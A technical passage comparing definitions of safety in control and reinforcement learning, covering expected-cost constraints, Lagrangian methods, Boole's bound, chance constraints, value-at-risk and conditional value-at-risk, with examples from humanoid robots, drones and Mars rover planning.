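# Value-at-risk, conditional value-at-risk and positive invariance as definitions of safety in control and reinforcement learning

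## Background: runs, losses, safe states and limits on average cost

In control theory and reinforcement learning, a definition of safety is a mathematical condition on a system's behavior that an engineer can design for and test. Control theory studies how to steer physical systems such as aircraft or chemical reactors. Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns to choose better actions by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Both fields deal with systems that act step by step in an environment that is not fully predictable, and they have produced several definitions of safety that are not equivalent. One limits the average cost of running the system. Another limits the probability of a bad outcome, which leads to value-at-risk. A third limits the average of the worst outcomes, which is called conditional value-at-risk. A fourth, positive invariance,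 requires that the system never leave a chosen set of states.

Researchers have not settled on a single definition of safety. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) sorted the criteria then in use into worst-case, risk-sensitive, constrained and "other", and placed value-at-risk in the last group. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) still found the term "heavily overloaded", with four uses: consistent performance, respect for constraints, an objective that matches the true purpose of the task, and provision for human intervention. Limits on cost, probability or the state all fall under respect for constraints, and they assume that someone has specified the right limits.

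### A robot as a Markov decision process

The standard model of such a system is the Markov decision process. For example, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for the Unitree G1, a walking humanoid robot, in simulation and then ran them on the real machine. The state s at one instant consists of the angles and speeds of the robot's joints, the height and tilt of its base, and the contact of its feet with the ground. An action a is a set of target positions for the joints, which a low-level controller then tracks. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each next state s′ after the robot takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The transitions are probabilistic because the same action can have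 different effects. During training, Mestres and colleagues varied the friction of the floor, disturbed the base and added errors to the joint readings to prepare the controllers for the variation they would meet on hardware.

A policy π picks the action, either outright or by drawing it from a distribution π(a | s). The horizon N is the number of steps over which one judges safety. The G1's policy acts 50 times a second in episodes of 10 seconds, so N = 500. A run is the complete sequence of states and actions from start to horizon (papers also say trajectory or episode). Its probability is the product of the chances along the way:

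P(run) = μ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Here μ is the distribution of starting states. The designer controls only the factors that contain π, and the environment determines the rest. An expected cost or a probability of failure is an average over runs, weighted by their probabilities.

### What a definition can judge

A safety definition can use a single number, the loss, to measure how badly a run went. A higher loss is always worse, so negating a reward turns it into a loss. We write α for the share of worst outcomes considered, so α = 0.05 means the 5% of runs with the highest losses. Some papers write 0.95 instead.

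A definition of safety can instead restrict the states that the system visits during a run. For the walking task, Mestres and colleagues require the base to be at least 0.67 metres high, the roll to be within 0.35 radians of upright and the pitch within 0.5, and the centre of pressure to be inside the polygon that the feet span. The states that meet all these limits form the allowed set. Mestres and colleagues, like many authors, call it the safe set, but a state in it is not necessarily safe. A robot that leans forward by 0.49 radians and is tipping fast is still in the set, but it may leave at the next instant whatever its motors do. Invariant sets are used to determine whether a system can stay in the allowed set.

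To convert the states a run visits into a loss, we can add 1 for each step outside the allowed set and 0 for every other step. The loss is then the number of unsafe steps, and a loss of zero means the run never left the set. The loss doesn't show how the unsafe steps were grouped, so a loss of 20 could mean 20 separate one-step stumbles or one fall lasting 20 steps (0.4 seconds).

The way we summarise losses matters because two policies can have the same average loss even when one has much larger worst-case losses. In a hypothetical example, policy A loses 10 in 10% of runs, like a robot that often bumps into furniture. Policy B loses 100 in 1% of runs, like a robot that occasionally falls down the stairs. Neither loses anything in its other runs, so both lose 1 on average (0.10 × 10 = 1 and 0.01 × 100 = 1).

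García and Fernández call a criterion that looks only at the average "risk-neutral", because it ignores the variance and everything else about the spread of outcomes. (The variance of the loss is 9 for A and 99 for B.) They reproduce an example by Matthias Heger in which two policies have different averages. If loss is measured as the shortfall from the first policy's average result, the first policy loses 0 on average and 267 at worst, while the second always loses 1. The risk-neutral criterion therefore picks the first, although a cautious designer would prefer the second.

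### The expected-cost constraint

The usual formulation in safe reinforcement learning works with averages all the same. Besides the ordinary task loss ℓ(s, a), for instance slow progress, each step carries a safety cost c(s, a). The problem is to find the policy with the lowest expected task loss among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget d:

minimise J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ ℓ(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to C(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

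The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight, unless γ = 1, in which case all steps count equally. A Markov decision process with a limit on average cost is called a constrained Markov decision process, after the title of Eitan Altman's 1999 book. The expectation is taken under the real system's dynamics, which the learner does not know. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines both averages this way, so the learner has to estimate from experience the average cost that it must keep within the limit.

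Most solution methods turn the constraint into a price. They introduce a number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, and form the Lagrangian

F(π, λ) = J(π) + λ · (C(π) − d)

and then look for the policy that minimises F when λ takes its worst value for that policy. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this min-max problem, written with rewards, as the typical route. To see that it is the original problem in another form, imagine an opponent who sets λ after seeing the policy. If the policy is over budget, C(π) − d is positive and the opponent can drive F to infinity by raising λ. If the policy is under budget, any positive λ only lowers F, so the opponent chooses zero and F equals J(π). The minimum therefore falls on the best policy among those within budget.

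The Lagrangian is useful because any standard learning algorithm can work on it once λ is fixed. The term λd is then a constant, and the rest is an ordinary sum of step losses ℓ + λc. Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024) point out in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the Lagrangian with fixed λ is the expected return of a new reward function.

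There remains the choice of λ. A common rule runs the current policy for a while, measures its cost and adjusts:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (measured cost − d))

with a small step size η. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation, which rises while the policy is over budget and can fall once the policy has become cautious. The two adjustments can also chase each other. If λ reacts too slowly the policy breaks the budget in the meantime, and the price may then overshoot. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel borrowed a remedy from control engineering and added terms that respond to the present violation and to its rate of change.

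A designer could instead fix the penalty weight by hand. Mestres and colleagues compared several methods on a squatting task in which the robot's base had to stay at least 0.4 metres high. Their constrained method was safer than PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm with an adjustable penalty weight. Ordinary training with a fixed penalty did about as well as their method if the weight was right, but the right weight differed greatly from task to task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

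### Why averages are attractive

The case for the expected-cost constraint rests on addition. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, however strongly the steps depend on one another. The lowest penalised loss that one can expect from state s onwards, V(s), therefore obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = minₐ { ℓ(s, a) + λ c(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

With a finite horizon, V also depends on the number of steps left. The best action depends only on its immediate penalised loss and the value of the states it may lead to, not on earlier events. A planner who knows the transition probabilities can compute V by working backwards from the horizon, and a learner can estimate it from samples. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the formulation's popularity to this similarity between the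 safety cost and the ordinary value function. Probabilities of exceeding a threshold and averages over the worst runs do not add up across steps in this way.

According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), swapping the order of the minimum and the maximum does not change the optimal value if rewards are bounded and at least one policy meets the constraints with some margin. This is surprising because the averages are not convex functions of the policy. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), shows the underlying structure by describing a policy by the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair. Both averages are linear in these frequencies, and the frequencies that some policy can achieve satisfy a set of linear equations. With finitely many states and actions, the problem is therefore a linear program.

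There is also a practical argument for limiting average cost. Mestres and colleagues wanted to limit the probability that a run ever leaves the allowed set, and their theory covers such a limit directly. But training on it tended to stall, possibly because a single yes or no per run is a sparse signal. In their experiments they used an expected cost instead, with a smoothed version that also varies inside the allowed set and encourages the robot to stay away from the boundary.

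Even the correct multipliers do not guarantee the correct policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remainder as possible in a third region between them. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards can ensure that a learner finds this policy. A problem with a single weighted reward always has an optimal policy that never randomises, and at the correct weights the good policy earns the same weighted reward as some bad ones. They therefore keep updating the multipliers while the system operates and include them in the state given to the policy.

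### What an average leaves out

If the safety cost is the loss, policies A and B both have an expected cost of 1, so for any budget d, either both meet it or both exceed it. The Lagrangian doesn't distinguish them either, since it adds the same penalty λ(1 − d) to both for every value of the multiplier λ.

The expected-cost constraint also doesn't limit the cost of any particular run. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it allows violations in every run as long as their amount stays under the threshold, which makes it a poor fit for driving, where one collision is too many. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about a process with a maximum temperature. The guarantee is statistical, over many episodes, so the temperature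 can still exceed the maximum in individual episodes. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car that has to reach a charging station on the energy in its battery. If the average trip needs slightly less energy than the battery holds, the car satisfies the constraint but may still run out of energy on nearly half of its trips.

Averaging also pools runs that start in different situations. The blog post on constrained processes gives a two-state example in which only the first step counts. In the left state, the system can stay put or move right, and moving earns a task reward but incurs a cost of 1. A run that starts in the right state receives a credit of 1, and the budget is zero. If every run starts on the left, the policy must never move. If one run in three starts on the right, the best policy within budget moves from the left state half of the time. The same action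 in the same state becomes acceptable because other runs had a better start. This is reasonable for an operator who pays for a whole fleet, but harder to defend to someone standing next to the robot that started on the left.

Discounting also distorts the expected cost by giving later losses less weight. With γ = 0.99, a fall at the last of the G1's 500 steps has weight 0.99⁴⁹⁹, about 0.0066, so it counts for roughly one 150th of a fall at the start. If policy B's loss of 100 always arrives 9.2 seconds into the run, it adds about 1 to the discounted total, and B's expected cost drops from 1 to 0.01. Policy A's expected cost stays at 1 if its loss of 10 comes at the start. B can therefore meet a stricter limit on expected cost than A, even though B's failures are the catastrophic ones.

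Designers often derive the discounted budget from a frequency. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) turns a limit of 10% dangerous steps into a budget of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, explicitly assuming that dangerous steps are spread evenly over the run. Without that assumption, the number of dangerous steps the budget allows depends on when they occur. In a run of 500 steps, a discounted budget of 10 allows 10 dangerous steps if they come at the beginning and 277 if they come at the end.

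### From average to probability: Boole's bound

An expected cost can nevertheless support a claim about the probability of failure. Let Uₜ be 1 if the state at step t lies outside the allowed set and 0 if it lies inside. If a run is ever unsafe, at least one Uₜ equals 1, so the sum of the Uₜ is at least 1. If the run is never unsafe, the sum is 0. In both cases the indicator of "ever unsafe" is no larger than the sum. Taking expectations gives

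P(ever unsafe) ≤ Σₜ P(unsafe at step t) = E[number of unsafe steps]

This is Boole's inequality, also known as the union bound, and it holds even if the steps are not independent. The probability of ever leaving the allowed set stays below δ if the expected number of unsafe steps is below δ, or equivalently if the expected share of unsafe steps is below δ/N. For the G1 and δ = 1%, this limit on the share is 0.00002.

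Chen and colleagues stress that the converse fails. Consider a humanoid that falls in 1% of runs, always at step 100, and stays down for the remaining 400 steps. Its probability of ever being unsafe is 0.01, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 4, which is useless as an upper bound on a probability. The policy meets a 1% limit on the probability of failure, yet it exceeds the substitute limit on the expected count by a factor of 400. The bound is loose because it counts the same fall 400 times. If the run ends at the first unsafe step, the expected count equals the probability of failure.

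Chen and colleagues bound how much performance is lost by using the stricter substitute. The best achievable task loss under the limit on the share of unsafe steps exceeds the best under the limit on probability by at most λ*δ(N − 1)/N, where λ* is the optimal multiplier for the share. The result assumes a class of policies rich enough to represent any behaviour. It suggests that little is lost when δ is very small, but λ* itself depends on δ and is large where the constraint is hard to meet.

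Discounting weakens the bound. Every weight γᵗ is at least γᴺ⁻¹, so the undiscounted count is at most the discounted count divided by γᴺ⁻¹, or about 151 times the discounted count for 500 steps and γ = 0.99. Mestres and colleagues derive a tighter bound for a designer who keeps the allowance of δ/N per step and discounts the whole sum. The guaranteed limit rises from δ to κδ, where κ is the average of 1/γᵗ over the steps t = 0 to N − 1. With the G1's horizon and γ = 0.99, κ is about 30, so a nominal limit of 1% guarantees only a limit of 30%. With γ = 0.999, the guaranteed limit is 1.3%. Dividing the allowance by κ restores the original guarantee but requires more caution. Mestres and colleagues discounted anyway because it worked better in practice.

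As the horizon N grows, the permitted share δ/N shrinks towards zero, and any discount below 1 makes the correction factor grow without bound. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) rewrites chance constraints as cumulative costs so that ordinary learning methods apply. It therefore preserves the safety guarantee only up to a horizon that the designer chooses.

### How the common constraints relate

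Wachi, Shen and Sui's survey collects seven constraint formulations from the literature and uses two relations to describe which can replace which. One constraint *converts* into another if costs and limits can be chosen so that the two constraints allow exactly the same policies. One constraint *conservatively replaces* another if every policy that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, but not necessarily the reverse. "Almost surely" means with probability one.

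| Constraint | Condition | Relation to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d | Converts into expected per-step cost |
| State constraint | E[Σₜ γᵗ Uₜ] ≤ d | Special case of expected cumulative cost |
| Joint chance constraint | P(ever unsafe) ≤ δ | State constraint with γ = 1 and d = δ conservatively replaces it |
| Expected per-step cost, varying limit | E[c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dₜ at every t | Covers expected cumulative cost and the state constraint |
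| Almost-sure cumulative cost | P(Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d) = 1 | Converts into almost-sure per-step cost with varying limit |
| Almost-sure per-step cost, fixed limit | P(c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d) = 1 at every t | Special case of the varying limit |
| Almost-sure per-step cost, varying limit | P(c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ dₜ) = 1 at every t | Covers the other almost-sure constraints |

Boole's bound gives the replacement for the joint chance constraint. The conversions from cumulative to per-step limits track the remaining budget, which starts at η₀ = d. Each step subtracts its cost from the budget and divides the result by the discount factor γ: ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ))/γ. Since costs are never negative, the total discounted cost stays within d exactly when each step's cost is at most the budget remaining at that step, ηₜ.

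The conversion is usable for the almost-sure constraints. The remaining budget depends on the run so far, but the system can track it as an extra component of the state. For expected costs, the conversion is still mathematically correct but much less useful than the table suggests. The limit at step t is then the expected remaining budget under the policy being used, so engineers cannot write down the limits as a per-step rule before choosing the policy.

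A total that never exceeds d cannot exceed d on average, so the almost-sure cumulative constraint is a conservative replacement for the expected one. But a total that averages at most d can still far exceed d in some runs. With a limit of 50 on the loss, the expected-cost constraint admits both A and B, since each has an average loss of 1. The almost-sure constraint admits only A, because B can lose 100, however rarely.

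In practice, most of the field uses the more lenient constraints. The survey lists more algorithms for expected cumulative cost than for any other constraint, and most algorithms in the widely used software libraries handle either that constraint or its almost-sure counterpart. Wachi, Shen and Sui observe that the almost-sure constraints usually improve safety but worsen task performance, and they leave the choice to the application. The earlier *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) is stricter about exploration in hazardous places. It argues that safety "on average" is not enough for a Mars rover, which a single violation may destroy. It builds on the almost-sure per-step constraint with a varying limit, and states that this formulation does not cover expected-cost, chance or conditional value-at-risk constraints.

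Under the strict formulation, a system can reach a state from which no policy can comply, a problem that is easy to miss when looking only at average cost. This happens, for example, if the limit at some step is 0.1 and every available action has a cost of 0.5. The 2023 paper deals with this by assuming an emergency stop that returns the system to its starting state. A rover far from any engineer, or a humanoid robot already past its balance point, has no such action, so these systems have to steer away from such states well before reaching them.

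## Limiting the probability of a bad outcome: value-at-risk and chance constraints

Policies A and B have the same average loss but differ in how often they exceed a given loss. A designer can limit this frequency directly by choosing a loss c and a small probability α, and requiring that runs exceed c with probability at most α. Control engineers call this requirement a chance constraint. Finance expresses the same idea as an amount of loss, called value-at-risk.

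### Value-at-risk

The value-at-risk (VaR) of a loss L at tail level α is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR(α) = min { η : P(L > η) ≤ α }

The value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest threshold η that the loss exceeds with probability at most α. In this example, α is 5%. Policy A loses 10 in 10% of runs and 0 in the rest. Its loss exceeds any η from 0 to just below 10 in 10% of runs, which is too often, but it never exceeds 10, so A's VaR is 10. Policy B loses 100 in 1% of runs and 0 in the rest. Its loss exceeds 0 in only 1% of runs, which is within the 5% limit, but it exceeds any negative η in every run, so B's VaR is 0.

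By this measure B is safer, although it is the one that falls down the stairs. VaR does not depend on how large the losses in the excluded 5% are. The ranking also depends on the tail level. At 0.5%, B's VaR is 100 and A's is still 10, and at 10% both are 0.

The constraint "VaR at level α is at most c" is the same as "the loss exceeds c with probability at most α". The proof has two directions:

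- Suppose P(L > c) ≤ α. Then c is one of the numbers η in the definition. VaR is the smallest of them, so it is at most c.
- Suppose VaR(α) ≤ c. By definition, the loss exceeds VaR(α) with probability at most α. Raising the threshold from VaR(α) to c can only lower that probability, so P(L > c) ≤ α.

To check a VaR limit, an engineer therefore needs only the share of runs that exceed c. With c = 50, policy A never exceeds c and policy B exceeds it in 1% of runs. Both satisfy a 5% limit, but only A satisfies a 0.5% limit. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) apply the same constraint to finance, where the bad event may be a margin call, and to robotics, where it may be a destroyed component.

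### Per-step and joint limits

A limit on the probability of leaving the allowed set can apply to each step or to the whole run:

- per-step: P(unsafe at step t) ≤ δ for every t
- joint: P(unsafe at any step of the run) ≤ δ

The joint chance constraint is also a limit on VaR. If the loss L is the number of unsafe steps, the constraint requires that P(L > 0) ≤ δ, or equivalently that VaR(δ) is at most 0.

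Limiting the probability of being unsafe at each step implies little about the probability that a whole run is safe. Suppose the G1 humanoid is unsafe with probability 1% at each of its 500 steps. If the same 1% of runs are unsafe at every step, the other 99% are completely safe. If the steps are independent, only 0.7% of runs are completely safe (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). Every run could even contain five unsafe steps, as long as their positions vary so that each step is unsafe in 1% of runs.

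Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) argue in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that the joint constraint is generally more meaningful for tasks with a finite horizon. They attribute the popularity of per-step limits to tasks that never end, where the probability of staying safe forever is zero under mild assumptions.

The joint constraint is harder to plan for because the probability of failure is not the sum of the probabilities of being unsafe at each step. An unsafe state at step 300 raises the probability of failure only if the run was safe until then, and a planning method that works backwards from the horizon has no information about the earlier steps.

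### Chance-constrained dynamic programming

Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, get around this difficulty with Boole's bound. They limit the expected number of unsafe steps to δ, which is at least as strict as the joint constraint and does add up. They then charge a price λ for each unsafe step. For a fixed λ, the planner can solve the penalised problem backwards from the horizon with the Bellman equation. A second backward pass computes the expected number of unsafe steps under the resulting policy, which Ono and colleagues call the risk-to-go:

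rₜ(s) = U(s) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) rₜ₊₁(s′), where a is the policy's action and U(s) is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere

The risk-to-go never rises as λ increases, so a root-finding algorithm can search for the smallest λ that meets the limit. It keeps one value that is too low to meet the limit and one that is high enough, and narrows the gap between them. It returns the policy for the higher value, typically after 10 to 30 iterations.

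Other planners divide the risk budget explicitly. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) gives each constraint its own risk bound δᵢ, requires the bounds to sum to at most δ, and treats the division as a resource allocation problem. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still relies on such a split. An equal division is simple but wasteful. With a budget of 1% over 50 steps, each step would get 0.02%, but a vehicle would leave most of that unused on open ground and need more at a narrow gap between obstacles.

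Ono and colleagues' method does not divide the risk budget among the steps in advance. It gives risk the same weight λ at every step, so the policy accepts risk wherever doing so reduces ordinary loss by more than λ times the added risk. The vehicle therefore uses most of its risk budget at the gap. How much it uses there can also depend on where the disturbances have taken it.

In a simulated path-planning task on a 100 × 100 grid, limiting the probability of failure to 10% produced a route through a narrow gap. Limits of 1% and 0.1% led through a wider gap, and 0.01% led to a longer detour. On a second map, Ono and colleagues simulated each policy 10,000 times. With limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the vehicle failed in 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06% of runs, though the last figure is based on only six failures.

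These results suggest that using Boole's bound loses little, whereas Schmid and colleagues describe the bound as conservative, especially over long horizons. How loose the bound is depends on how long a failure lasts. At the 10% limit, the expected number of unsafe steps was 0.087, so a failing run contained about 1.08 unsafe steps on average (0.087/0.0805). The bound is far looser for a humanoid that falls and stays down, because a failing run then contains many unsafe steps.

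Schmid and colleagues avoid Boole's bound by adding a flag b to the state. The flag is 1 while the run is safe and changes permanently to 0 at the first unsafe state. The probability of a safe run is then the expected value of the flag at the horizon. The planner can subtract λb from the final loss and use dynamic programming again, without approximation.

In the exact solution, the flag stays at 0 after the first violation, so the policy minimises only the ordinary loss from then on. If a delivery drone has clipped one tree, nothing in the constraint keeps it away from the next. Schmid and colleagues themselves call the optimal policies potentially "controversial", because when all safe actions incur a high loss, the best policy may choose actions that are likely to violate the limit.

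### The case for limiting a probability

Many failures are yes-or-no events, and engineers often state the requirement as a probability. Before the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the atmosphere, ground operators had to decide whether to correct their trajectories. According to Ono and colleagues, they checked whether the probability of a safe landing was above a threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. A chance constraint can use such a threshold directly. It ignores the size of the failure, but this matters little when any failure would mean losing the rover.

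A chance constraint also spares the designer from putting a price on a catastrophe. The usual alternative is to add a penalty for failure to the loss, but as a summary of the method in Tech Briefs notes, an arbitrary penalty does not explicitly limit the probability of failure. Ono and colleagues' simulated Mars landing shows how hard it would be to guess the right penalty. They used real terrain data and measured the loss as the distance that the rover must drive from its landing site to its scientific targets:

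| Limit on failure | Price λ found by the method | Computed bound on failure | Expected drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725 m | 0.990% | 637.8 m |
| 0.1% | 801 m | 0.016% | 644.8 m |
| 0.01% | 911 m | 0.0094% | 645.5 m |

A penalty equal to 725 metres of driving enforces the 1% limit, though it would be absurd as an estimate of the rover's value. A penalty only 26% higher enforces a limit a hundred times stricter, so an engineer who set the penalty by hand could easily miss the intended risk by a factor of ten or more. The chance constraint also makes the trade-off easy to discuss, because engineers can weigh seven metres of expected driving against tightening the limit from 1% to 0.1%.

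The middle row shows a limitation of using a single λ. At a λ of about 800, the best aiming point jumps from one scientific target to another with fewer obstacles around it, and the risk drops so abruptly that no λ gives a risk close to 0.1%. Schmid and colleagues show that an optimal policy may have to choose at random, once before the start, between two deterministic policies. Here, using the 1% policy for about 9% of landings and the 0.1% policy for the rest would bring the overall risk up to the 0.1% limit and shorten the expected drive by about 60 centimetres.

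### Why rare failures are hard to learn from

Both planning methods assume known transition probabilities. A reinforcement learner has to estimate the probability of failure from runs, and also its gradient, which is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters θ. For a policy that draws its actions at random, the gradient is

∇P(L > c) = E[ 1{L > c} · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The sum points in the direction that makes the actions of a run more likely, and the learner moves in the opposite direction. The factor 1{L > c} is 1 if the run exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, so only failed runs contribute to this basic form of the estimate. A run with a loss of 49 contributes nothing, just like a run with a loss of 0, even though it almost exceeded the threshold.

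If 1% of runs fail, a batch of 100 runs contains no failures 37% of the time, and the estimated probability and gradient are then both zero. Tangri and Calliess measure the estimation error by the relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. For a failure probability p estimated from n runs, it equals (1 − p)/(pn). This is about 1 in the example, so the typical error is about as large as the probability. They show that, under some regularity assumptions, the relative variance of the gradient also grows like 1/(pn). A limit ten times stricter therefore requires about ten times as many runs for the same relative accuracy.

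### Bounding the probability by mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess's algorithm, Canary, replaces the probability with an upper bound that depends only on the mean μ and the variance σ² of the loss. Cantelli's inequality states that, if μ is below c,

P(L ≥ c) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (c − μ)²)

Policy B has mean 1 and variance 99. At the threshold of 50, the bound is 99/(99 + 49²) = 99/2500, or about 4%, while the true probability is 1%. Policy A has variance 9, so its bound is about 0.4%, while the true probability is zero. The bound is cautious, but it distinguishes A from B, which an expected cost does not.

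How cautious the bound is depends on the threshold. At c = 100 the bound for B is 99/(99 + 99²), which is exactly 1%, the true probability of losing at least 100. If losses can take any real value, no bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter. If losses are never negative, Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability by μ/c, is sometimes tighter. At the threshold of 50 it gives 2% for B, but also 2% for A.

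Cantelli's bound is at most α exactly when

μ + σ · √(1/α − 1) ≤ c

For α = 2%, the square root is 7, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the threshold. With c = 50, policy A passes this test (1 + 7 × 3 = 22). Policy B fails (1 + 7 × 9.95 ≈ 71), although it exceeds the threshold in only 1% of runs.

Training on this condition requires the variance to be written as a sum over steps. If yₜ is the cost accumulated before step t and cₜ is the cost of step t, the square of the total cost is Σₜ (cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ). For costs of 3 and then 4, this gives 9 + (16 + 24) = 49, which is 7². Canary adds yₜ to the state so that each term depends only on the current state and action. It then updates the policy with a version of constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits how far the policy can change in one update.

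The advantage is that every run with some cost contributes to the mean and variance, even if it stays well below the threshold. The relative variance is then of order 1/(fn), where f is the share of runs with any cost. A robot that uses battery power at every step has f = 1, however strict the limit. Under policy B, f is only 1%, and a batch without a failure has a mean and variance of zero, so Canary gets no more information from it than a method that counts failures would.

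Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three simulated tasks with a 2% limit on the probability of exceeding a cost threshold. A four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery, an agent moves to a target among hazards, and an agent crosses a small frozen lake with icy tiles. They trained each method 30 times. The table gives the average share of runs that exceeded the threshold in the second half of training and, in brackets, the share of trainings in which this figure was at most 2%.

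| Method | Battery | Hazards | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% (100%) | 1.1% (87%) | 1.6% (87%) |
| CPO, counting failures | 3.0% (0%) | 6.0% (0%) | 4.1% (7%) |
| CVaR-CPO, limiting conditional value-at-risk | 3.8% (0%) | 1.5% (87%) | 2.0% (53%) |
| PPO, no constraint | 69.4% (0%) | 51.2% (0%) | 30.8% (0%) |

Canary had the lowest failure rate in every task, but the abstract overstates the result when it claims that only Canary reliably satisfies the constraint in all of them. In two tasks, 4 of the 30 training runs ended above the limit, and in the hazard task CVaR-CPO did equally well by this measure. Canary's caution also reduced its reward, which was lower than that of CPO and CVaR-CPO in all three tasks. On the battery task it earned 81, compared with 203 for CPO and 1,321 without a constraint.

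Cantelli's inequality also did not guarantee the low failure rates in the first two tasks. The typical margin between mean and threshold was 6.1 standard deviations in the battery task and 5.0 in the hazard task, short of the required seven. These margins guarantee only that the failure rates are at most 2.6% and 3.8%. The actual rates were lower because the inequality allows for worse distributions than the ones that occurred. Assuming a normal distribution, however, would have understated the failure rate in the battery task by a factor of about two million. Tangri and Calliess also prove a limit on how far a single update can break the constraint, but this limit becomes infinite for undiscounted costs, which all three experiments used.

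### Safe learning on humanoid and aerial robots

Mestres and colleagues approach the problem through the update rule. Let V be the amount by which the policy exceeds its limit, for example P(ever unsafe) − δ. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes a change to the parameters, and their method takes the nearest change ξ that satisfies

k V + ∇V · ξ + (β/2) |ξ|² ≤ 0

with positive constants k and β. As long as the policy is within its limit, V is negative and may rise, but by less and less as the policy approaches the limit. If the policy is over the limit, the change has to reduce V. A proposal that already meets the condition goes through unaltered. The designer has no penalty weight to tune.

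For a joint chance constraint, the theory guarantees with high probability that a policy that starts safe stays close to its limit throughout training. But this guarantee requires accurate estimates. If δ is 10% and the estimated probability of failure must stay within one percentage point of the truth, with 99% confidence over all roughly 7,900 updates in the walking task, the theory requires about 240,000 runs per update. The condition for the gradient may require many more. In the experiment, each update used 32 steps from each of 2,048 simulated robots, as many steps as 131 complete runs.

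Mestres and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no constraint in training with a smoothed cost, and set its nominal limit at 10% for the humanoid and 5% for a small Crazyflie drone. With their discount factor of 0.99, these limits guarantee nothing, because correcting for discounting turns the humanoid's 10% into about 300% and multiplies the drone's 5% by about 2,300 over its 1,000 steps.

The measured results were much better than these guarantees. In simulation, the walking humanoid broke its limits in far fewer runs than one trained with ordinary PPO and ended with comparable reward. In a crawling task, the robot learned to keep its base and head no higher than 0.2 metres as Mestres and colleagues gradually lowered the ceiling from 0.3 metres. A robot trained with PPO exceeded the limit.

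The drone had to fly to a target that changed every five seconds while avoiding fixed and moving obstacles, some of which headed straight for it. Mestres and colleagues penalized ordinary PPO for entering the safety margin and for collisions, but it still gave up safety for a higher return, and larger penalties made its training unstable. Their own method kept the violation rate low throughout training and achieved a comparable task return.

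These violation rates are the share of runs with at least one violation, so they estimate the joint probability, although training used a substitute for it. Mestres and colleagues publish the rates as curves averaged over five training runs. They also ran the policies on the real humanoid and drone. The drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena, but its flights were demonstrations with no reported number of trials, so they do not establish a failure probability for the hardware.

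## Limiting the average of the worst outcomes: conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst share α of runs. Unlike VaR, it rises when the losses beyond the threshold grow. With α = 5% again, policy A loses 10 in 10% of runs, so every run in its worst 5% loses 10 and its CVaR is 10. Policy B loses 100 in 1% of runs. Its worst 5% consist of that 1% and another 4% in which it loses nothing, so its CVaR is (1 × 100 + 4 × 0)/5 = 20. B is therefore riskier than A by CVaR, although A was riskier by VaR at the same level.

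The ranking still depends on the tail level α. At α = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average over all runs, which is 1 for both policies. At 10%, it is 10 for both. B's CVaR exceeds A's only when α is below 10%, and it reaches 100 at 1%. A designer who worries about failures in one run out of a hundred therefore has to pick a small α.

### A lump of probability at the cutoff

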